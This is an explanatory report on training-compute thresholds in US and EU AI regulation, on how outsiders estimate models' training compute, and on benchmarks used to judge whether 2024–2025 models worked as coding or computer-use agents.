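# AI agents of 2024–2025 trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

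## Training compute, thresholds and AI agents

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments have used it as a rough guide to which models need oversight. A United States executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the government, and a California bill of 2024 used the same threshold. In 2024 and 2025, developers began to release models that could repair software or operate a desktop computer with little human help. Whether these models exceeded the threshold affects how useful such thresholds can be, but it is hard to determine because most developers do not publish their models' training compute.

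The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount, in the way that kilometres measure a distance. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the near-identical abbreviations cause a good deal of confusion. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week of continuous running it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips at full rated speed would therefore reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. They would need about a year to reach 10^26. (Real chips run below their rated speed, so a real run would take longer.)

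The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, one tenth of this report's 10^26 limit. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

There is less agreement on which computation counts toward the training total. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

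Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that a running total would be impractical because other companies often fine-tune a finished model many times. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. A recital to the AI Act instead includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including the generation of synthetic training data.

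The case for leaving post-training out of compute counts was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Even then, Heim and Koessler reported that post-training improvements, which used little compute, could match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers have since begun training models extensively by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Repairing software is one such task, so a count that stops at pre-training may leave out the stage that mattered most for a coding agent.

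### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

A government can use a compute threshold either to require reporting or to ban training. Under the 2023 order, a company that exceeded 10^26 FLOP had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of its safety tests, but it could continue training. Some later proposals would ban training above a compute cap.

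*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists required reporting among the ways for governments to see what developers are doing, and puts "compute caps" under enforcement. The mechanism it discusses for caps is a physical limit on the networking between chips, which would make it hard to connect enough of them for a very large training run.

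Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They consider compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause, so they think a closer examination, with tests of the model's capabilities, should determine what its developer must do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer completes some paperwork and the regulator takes no further action.

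A cap has no such second stage. A cap set too low forbids harmless models, while one set too high permits the models it was supposed to prevent, and nobody can recall a model if its developer has published the parameters. A figure that worked tolerably as a filter might therefore be a poor cap. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a cap chosen with one particular ability in mind would become less strict each year even if the number stayed the same.

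### What turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in ordinary software called a scaffold, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the output, and the model writes its next request. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or text.

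A coding agent is a model in such a loop that reads, edits and tests a software project over many steps with little human help. In computer use, the model operates an ordinary computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives a screenshot, replies with an action, such as a click at a particular pixel or a keyboard shortcut, and then receives a new screenshot showing the result.

Memory in these systems is cruder than the word suggests. In the simplest scaffolds it is just the transcript of the session, which the software feeds back to the model before every new step. The amount of text the model must process therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, according to the documentation in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI models and their training compute.)

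Comparing benchmark scores with training compute is complicated because the scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled the scaffold, test environments and text limits it uses for coding tests. When it reran key models, their scores rose significantly without any additional training. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a good model in a poor scaffold, and published scores from different scaffolds are not directly comparable.

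### Three yardsticks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue, which is a bug report or request that a human programmer has since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. It has no access to the tests that decide the result, and its code must pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass only once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix has broken nothing else. OpenAI made this version in 2024 from an older, noisier set, after experts checked 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, with three experts reviewing each problem.

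On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers do the same. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and judged at least 59.4% of them defective. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, so most sensible repairs would fail. The 59.4% rate applies only to this subset, but it means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems (about 82) are defective, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

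The other defect raises scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Bad tests lower scores while leaked answers raise them, and nobody can separate the two effects. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement, are also broken. Scores from 2024 and 2025 remain decent evidence that a model could navigate a software project and fix something in it, but poor evidence that one model was a few points better than another.

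*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) tests computer use through 369 tasks on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When the model stops, a script written for that task checks only the final state of the machine, such as whether a spreadsheet contains the right cells or a website's cookies are gone. College students completed about 72% of the tasks.

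Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some scoring scripts are too strict and others far too lax. One task asks the model to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts any reduction, even one that leaves the cells too small to read. Probably a worse weakness for studying computer use is that about 15% of the tasks need only a typed command line, and in another 30% the model can replace much of the pointing and clicking with short programs. A model that codes well can therefore score well on OSWorld without being very good at using a mouse. The benchmark's developers also keep revising it. They changed most of the instructions in July 2025, which makes comparisons between 2024 and late 2025 scores less reliable. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and much harder test, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours,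 according to Epoch AI, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original benchmark.

METR's time horizon asks how long a piece of work a model can manage, and measures the length in human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, speeding up a trading simulator by rewriting its core for graphics chips, takes eight hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, and for each one took the geometric mean of the successful times. Then they ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

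p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts zero into one half. Two parameters are fitted: β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. That is a generous standard, and horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter.

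A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, based on how long it would take a person. People often misread it as how long the model can work alone, but agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. The person used for comparison is also new to the project, more like a freelancer than a long-time colleague. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

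The measure is also imprecise. In its January note, METR estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the strongest models of late 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the human times for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite METR adopted in January 2026 are expert estimates. They also reanalysed the results and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A good part of early agents' progress fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

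The figure also does not carry over to computer use, where METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual tasks. Comparisons across years need some care too, because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 earlier models when it enlarged the task suite. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. An update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These changes mainly concern models later than the agents of 2024 and 2025.

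### When a model counts as a working agent

These measures are too rough to support a fine ranking of agents against compute, so a simple test is more defensible. A model counts as a working agent if its developer released it for coding or computer use and it has a published score on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld or METR's time horizon. The release shows that the developer thought the model suitable for that work, and the score shows that somebody ran it on tasks with a definite right answer.

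The test sets no pass mark, so a model with a mediocre score qualifies. This is a weakness, because "working" then means only that the agent existed and could do some of the job. A pass mark would be worse, though, because the scaffold or a batch of broken tests could shift a score by a few points, and those points could then decide the verdict on a compute cap.

A score on one of the three evaluations is enough because none of them covers every model. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and a model built for coding may never have been tested on OSWorld. This approach still misses capable models with no published result on any of the three, so counts of agents below a given level of compute will tend to be too low.

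## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

Epoch AI's database lists 3,731 models and has a training-compute figure for 38% of them. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might have been but whose developers had disclosed too little to be sure.

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders estimate it from other public information. The best evidence is the size of the model and of its training data. Without those, they use the number of chips and the length of the run, or the money spent. If none of this is public, they use the model's test scores.

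### Parameters and training data

The most reliable method is to count the arithmetic. A model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the prediction costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters so that the prediction improves. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass costs about twice as much as the prediction. At nearly every layer of the model it takes two calculations of about the same size as the original one, one to find the adjustments and one to pass the error back to the layer before. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

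training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same total. The agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

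The formula gives slightly low estimates because it leaves out some of the work done by attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens around it. That work grows with the length of the text rather than with the number of parameters. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations component by component for three Llama 2 models and got totals 12% to 20% above the formula's. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions give 2.17 × 10^16 operations per training sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above the formula's estimate and puts the whole run at about 4.1 × 10^25. An error of this size hardly matters for a model that is a factor of 2.5 below 10^26 FLOP.

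Using the wrong parameter count can cause much larger errors. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, notes in its own compute estimates that only the active parameters belong in the formula (6 × parameters × training tokens). For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. Using the full parameter count would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the 10^26 threshold.

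A developer may train on the same data more than once, and each pass adds to the token count. If the only published figure is for pre-training data, the estimate leaves out post-training compute.

### Chips, time and utilisation

If the size of the model is secret, the machines that trained it may be easier to find out about. The calculation is then:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × rated speed per chip × utilisation

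Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into training. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its database handles missing figures, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. Individual measurements collected by Epoch AI range from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Developers rarely report utilisation, and the database has it for only 2% of models.

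GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example. OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor its training hardware. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined point to about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days, with 86,400 seconds in a day:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.05 × 10^11 chip-seconds

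At the A100's rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the cluster would have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At one-third utilisation, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the model. A 90-day run at 30% utilisation would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 100-day run at 50% would give 3.4 × 10^25.

The narrow range depends on the leak being accurate. In the original report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) attribute their information only to "many sources". Their firm, SemiAnalysis, later gave the same total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP and the same 90 to 100 days, but with about 20,000 chips instead of 25,000. Reaching that total with fewer chips would require utilisation of about 42% instead of 34%. The total probably came from the leak as well, in which case multiplying the chips by the days does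 little to confirm it.

Llama 2 70B is a better test of the method because both calculations are possible. Meta reported 1.72 million A100-hours for the model. Assuming 40% utilisation, Epoch AI estimated 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware, against 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%. Epoch AI still prefers to count operations where it can, because this avoids guessing the utilisation.

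The hardware method also depends on the number format. Chips work faster when they store each number with fewer digits. NVIDIA rates its H100, the successor to the A100, at 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. If a developer does not say which format it used, an outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, even if the utilisation figure is correct.

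### Working back from the cost

Sometimes the only public clue to a model's training compute is an executive's remark about the cost of training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of training runs by multiplying the number of chip-hours by the rental price of a chip-hour. Dividing a reported cost by that price gives an estimate of the chip-hours used.

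Suppose a developer says that a training run on H100 chips cost $30 million. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending put the usual price of an H100-hour at about $2, with a plausible range of $1.50 to $3. At $2, $30 million pays for 15 million chip-hours, or 5.4 × 10^10 chip-seconds. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run would use 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed and about 2.1 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The estimate falls to 1.1 × 10^25 at $3 an hour and 30% utilisation, and rises to 3.6 × 10^25 at $1.50 an hour and 50% utilisation.

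The bigger problem is that it is unclear what the speaker meant by cost. A company that owns its chips, or has a private deal with a cloud provider, pays less than the market rental price. Cottier and colleagues also calculated amortised costs, which count only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the run, and found that costs at rental prices were about twice as high on average. If the $30 million in the example was an amortised cost, the run used roughly twice as many chip-hours, and the estimate should be about 4 × 10^25.

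A cost figure that includes experiments, failed attempts or research staff leads to an overestimate of the final run's compute. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For the four models they studied closely, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost. Laws also differ on whether experiments should count. The figure can differ even more if it includes the full purchase price of the hardware. They estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, and that the chips and equipment cost $800 million to buy.

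A reported training cost can help show whether a run used less than 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs $140 million. The amortised cost might be half that. A developer who reports spending "a few tens of millions" is therefore probably describing a run below 10^26 FLOP, though the top of that range is close to the amortised cost. Epoch AI used a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

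### Imputation from benchmark scores

When no details about a closed model have leaked, the remaining evidence is its performance. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests, so Epoch AI estimates the compute from the scores.

Epoch AI collects benchmark results for models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using the same kind of function that METR uses for its time horizon. It then finds the compute at which the curve matches the closed model's score. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median of the estimates, so a single outlier has little effect.

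An invented benchmark shows the arithmetic. Suppose the fitted curve is

score = σ(2 · (log C − 25))

where C is training compute and the logarithm is to base ten. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50%. Solving for C gives

log C = 25 + ½ · ln(score / (1 − score))

so a score of 75% implies 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 80% implies 4.9 × 10^25. Near the top of the scale the curve flattens and small differences in score become large differences in compute. Going from 95% to 97% nearly doubles the estimate, from 3.0 × 10^26 to 5.5 × 10^26. A few broken test questions could account for those two points.

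A curve based on older models trained with less efficient methods also overestimates the training compute of an efficient new model. Epoch AI therefore kept only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it reasoned that the closed models of 2024 were probably more efficient than Llama. It did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

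Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves, and estimated that model's compute as if the model were closed. In one round it removed all three Llama 3 models together, which is harder because no closely related model remains in the data.

| Held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
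| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
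| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Because that interval closely matches the spread of the seven errors, it is best read as the range of error to expect for a single model. The sample is small, with seven results from three developers, and all of the models are open-weight. The method is mainly used on closed models from other companies, where outsiders cannot check the estimate.

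Imputed estimates can be far too low, as may have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 to general disappointment. Epoch AI's imputed figure is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. For its analysis of OpenAI's spending, however, Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges, at 30% utilisation, come to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ends, at 50%, come to 7 × 10^26. Estimates based on a model's scores will be too low if it used a great deal of compute to modest effect.

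### Why imputation fails for reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary pre-trained model. Both the long chains and the reinforcement learning break the link between score and training compute that imputation relies on.

Long answers take extra compute each time the model runs, but none of it counts as training. Reinforcement learning does count, but according to Transformer, for a time it needed very little compute for the performance it added. Epoch AI assumed that this stage took between 1% and 30% of the underlying model's training compute when it estimated the compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models.

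The invented benchmark shows the error that would result from using the curve anyway. If the underlying model scores 75%, the curve gives an estimate of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If reasoning then raises the score to 90%, the estimate rises to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 threshold, even though actual training compute has grown by at most 30%, to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI therefore excludes reasoning models from the method. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes o1, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving figures for them. It argues that each was probably built on a model at least as capable as an earlier one of that size, and that the companies had enough hardware. This is a reasonable argument that the models were above 10^25, but it doesn't establish whether any were also above 10^26. Total training compute has also become harder to estimate from pre-training figures,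 because spending on post-training is now approaching spending on pre-training, as Transformer reports.

### Confidence labels and the 10^26 line

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence label, and expects the true value to fall within that label's range 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31.

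An estimate is labelled Confident if the developer reports everything or if utilisation is the only guess. A missing number format can move it to Likely. It is labelled Speculative if the training time and the hardware are guesses, and the guide's example is GPT-4. Taken literally, that label gives GPT-4 a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, far wider than the leaked inputs alone would imply, because the range has to cover the chance that the leak is wrong.

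Each confidence label describes the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests. Epoch AI's separate list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP uses a different scale (High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative), on which GPT-4 is Low-precision.

If an estimate is too low by one of these error factors, the model's true training compute is still below 10^26 FLOP only if the estimate is below 10^26 divided by that factor.

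| Possible error | Factor | Largest estimate that stays below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation, mean error | 2.2 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| "Confident" | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Imputation, top of the 90% interval | 5 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| "Likely" | 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| "Speculative" | 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI imputed a training compute of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the early agents. The true figure would exceed 10^26 FLOP if that estimate were more than 2.8 times too low. For example, it would be 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP if the estimate were 2.2 times too low, and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP if it were five times too low.

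A model estimated at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the 10^26 line only if the estimate were more than 2.8 times too low. Two of the seven estimates in the leave-one-out test were off by more than that factor, but both were too high, and the worst underestimate was 2.1 times too low. The model is therefore probably below the line, though GPT-4.5 is a reason not to treat the test as a guarantee. Separate evidence, such as a credible remark about training cost, adds more confidence than another benchmark would, because an unusually inefficient model would make every benchmark-based estimate too low, while its cost would still reflect the compute used.

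## How the 10^26 figure was chosen, 2023–2024

The 10^26 figure entered law on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The drafters presented the figure as a temporary measure and gave no reason for choosing it, so the best evidence of their reasoning is what officials told reporters and other outsiders at the time.

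### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if their developers added safeguards.

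That definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can test what it will do. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to work out technical criteria for which models companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said at the time that experts did not know how to do this, as Henshall reported in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). Until the department had its criteria, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers.)

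A much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so few would come near 10^26. They are unsure whether compute is a good guide in biology, because data quality matters more there and researchers have published little on how performance grows with compute. By July 2024, one biological model had an estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP.

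The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 101,000 H100 chips at their rated 16-bit speed. A cluster of this size would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation. The 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 had about one-thirteenth of that capacity, so the hardware threshold, like the one for models, was well above the scale of GPT-4.

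The order also applied the 10^26 threshold to malicious hacking, so the same number covered several quite different dangers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for such hacking. Until the department defined those models, the order included any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the hardware threshold.

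These requirements did not forbid anything. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model's release, or even order the company to delete it. But the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct industry for national security. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought that using the act to require disclosure was already aggressive, and that using it against a developer would be "a stretch". The 2023 figure would have needed a firmer legal basis to work as a cap.

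The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### A line between GPT-4 and its successors

When the order came out, a senior official told reporters that the threshold would cover no system then on the market and was "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models". The trade publication CIO Dive printed the remark but wrongly described the threshold as a number of operations per second. Scharre, who attended a White House briefing before the order's release, likewise told Henshall that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but would probably cover the next generation of leading models.

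The arithmetic fits this explanation. GPT-4 was the most capable model available to the public, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 4.8

The threshold was therefore about 4.8 times GPT-4's training compute. At Epoch AI's growth rate, which Henshall cites as a doubling every six months, training compute would grow that much in 13 to 14 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest models would pass 10^26 in roughly the spring of 2024. So in October 2023, Epoch AI's trend suggested that the threshold would start to cover models in 2024. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary, but said that GPT-4 had reportedly needed a fifth of it and that the next generation would probably be covered. Scientific American also expected the rule to apply to the next version of GPT.

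The choice of 10^26 depends on the assumptions that models at GPT-4's level were safe enough to leave unreported and that anything much more dangerous would come from a much larger training run. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* sets out this reasoning in defence of thresholds. It argues that existing models such as GPT-4 could not design biological weapons, but their successors might. The leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so dangerous abilities would probably appear first in models of unprecedented size. A regulator could therefore set the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5, and test every model above it.

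Setting a compute threshold requires only a ranking of models by compute and some confidence that the ranking by danger is similar. It does not require knowing how much compute a given ability takes. The figure was therefore easy to choose in 2023, when nobody could say what abilities a model trained with 10^26 operations would have, but it gives no information about any particular ability.

### Agents in October 2023

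Working agents were one of the abilities that the next generation of models might bring. The first results on SWE-bench, the older and noisier set of problems behind SWE-bench Verified, came out in the same month as the order. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. A model that could repair real software unaided therefore seemed some way off, and it was natural to expect that it would need far more training compute.

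The evidence was weaker than it looked, because a benchmark score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A score of 1.96% set a minimum for what models of that size could do, but it gave much less information about what they might do with better tools or more post-training.

Officials had considered the risks from models that act rather than only answer questions. Companies covered by the order had to report the results of any safety tests they had run on certain dangers, including "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events" and the possibility that a model could replicate itself. But this duty began at 10^26 FLOP, and the order made no separate provision for smaller models that were good at using tools.

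### The European Union's lower line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". GPT-4 exceeds that threshold by a factor of two. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 the developer of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported passing the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it. No developer had officially reported a model at 10^26 FLOP.

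Heim and Koessler explain the gap by sorting models into three tiers relative to the frontier of mid-2024. A threshold at 10^26 covers only models larger than any yet released, so regulators deal with very few companies but may miss a dangerous model that already exists. A threshold at 10^25 also covers the best current models. Their developers had reported no dangerous abilities, but governments might want to check those claims. A threshold at 10^24 adds models behind the frontier, which gives a wide margin of safety but burdens many developers of harmless models. Heim and Koessler place the American order in the first tier and the AI Act in the second.

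Under the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meet this test. The Act sets no date for judging which models are most advanced, so Heim and Koessler infer that the standard changes over time and that the European Commission should adjust the threshold as the frontier advances. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The American interim rule had neither provision.

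It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include cheaper computing, which brings smaller companies above the threshold, and growing evidence that the models it covers are harmless. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances keeps the number of regulated companies small. But it also removes oversight from models of a given ability as better ones appear, which makes sense only if society has adapted to them by then.

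### Why use compute at all

Heim and Koessler's argument for compute as a first filter depends mostly on timing. A regulator that wants to identify a risky model before its release needs a measure that is available by then, and preferably before training. Capability tests require at least a partly trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Companies estimate the compute for a large run in advance because they have to budget for it. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

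They compare this with filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a full assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can check both numbers easily and use them to select cases for closer review, though neither number measures harm.

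The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is linked to harm only through a chain of imperfect correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. If the correlation at each step were 0.8, and each quantity depended directly only on the one before it, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. That can be enough for a filter that selects models for proper testing, but not for a cap, which restricts models without a further test.

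Heim and Koessler also considered whether post-training could undermine the figure. They advised regulators to judge existing models with their post-training included, and suggested an optional safety buffer of about a factor of ten for later improvements. The American figure was only about five times GPT-4's training compute. If better post-training methods improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in compute, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would perform like a 10^26 model trained with 2023 methods, and its developer would not have to report it.

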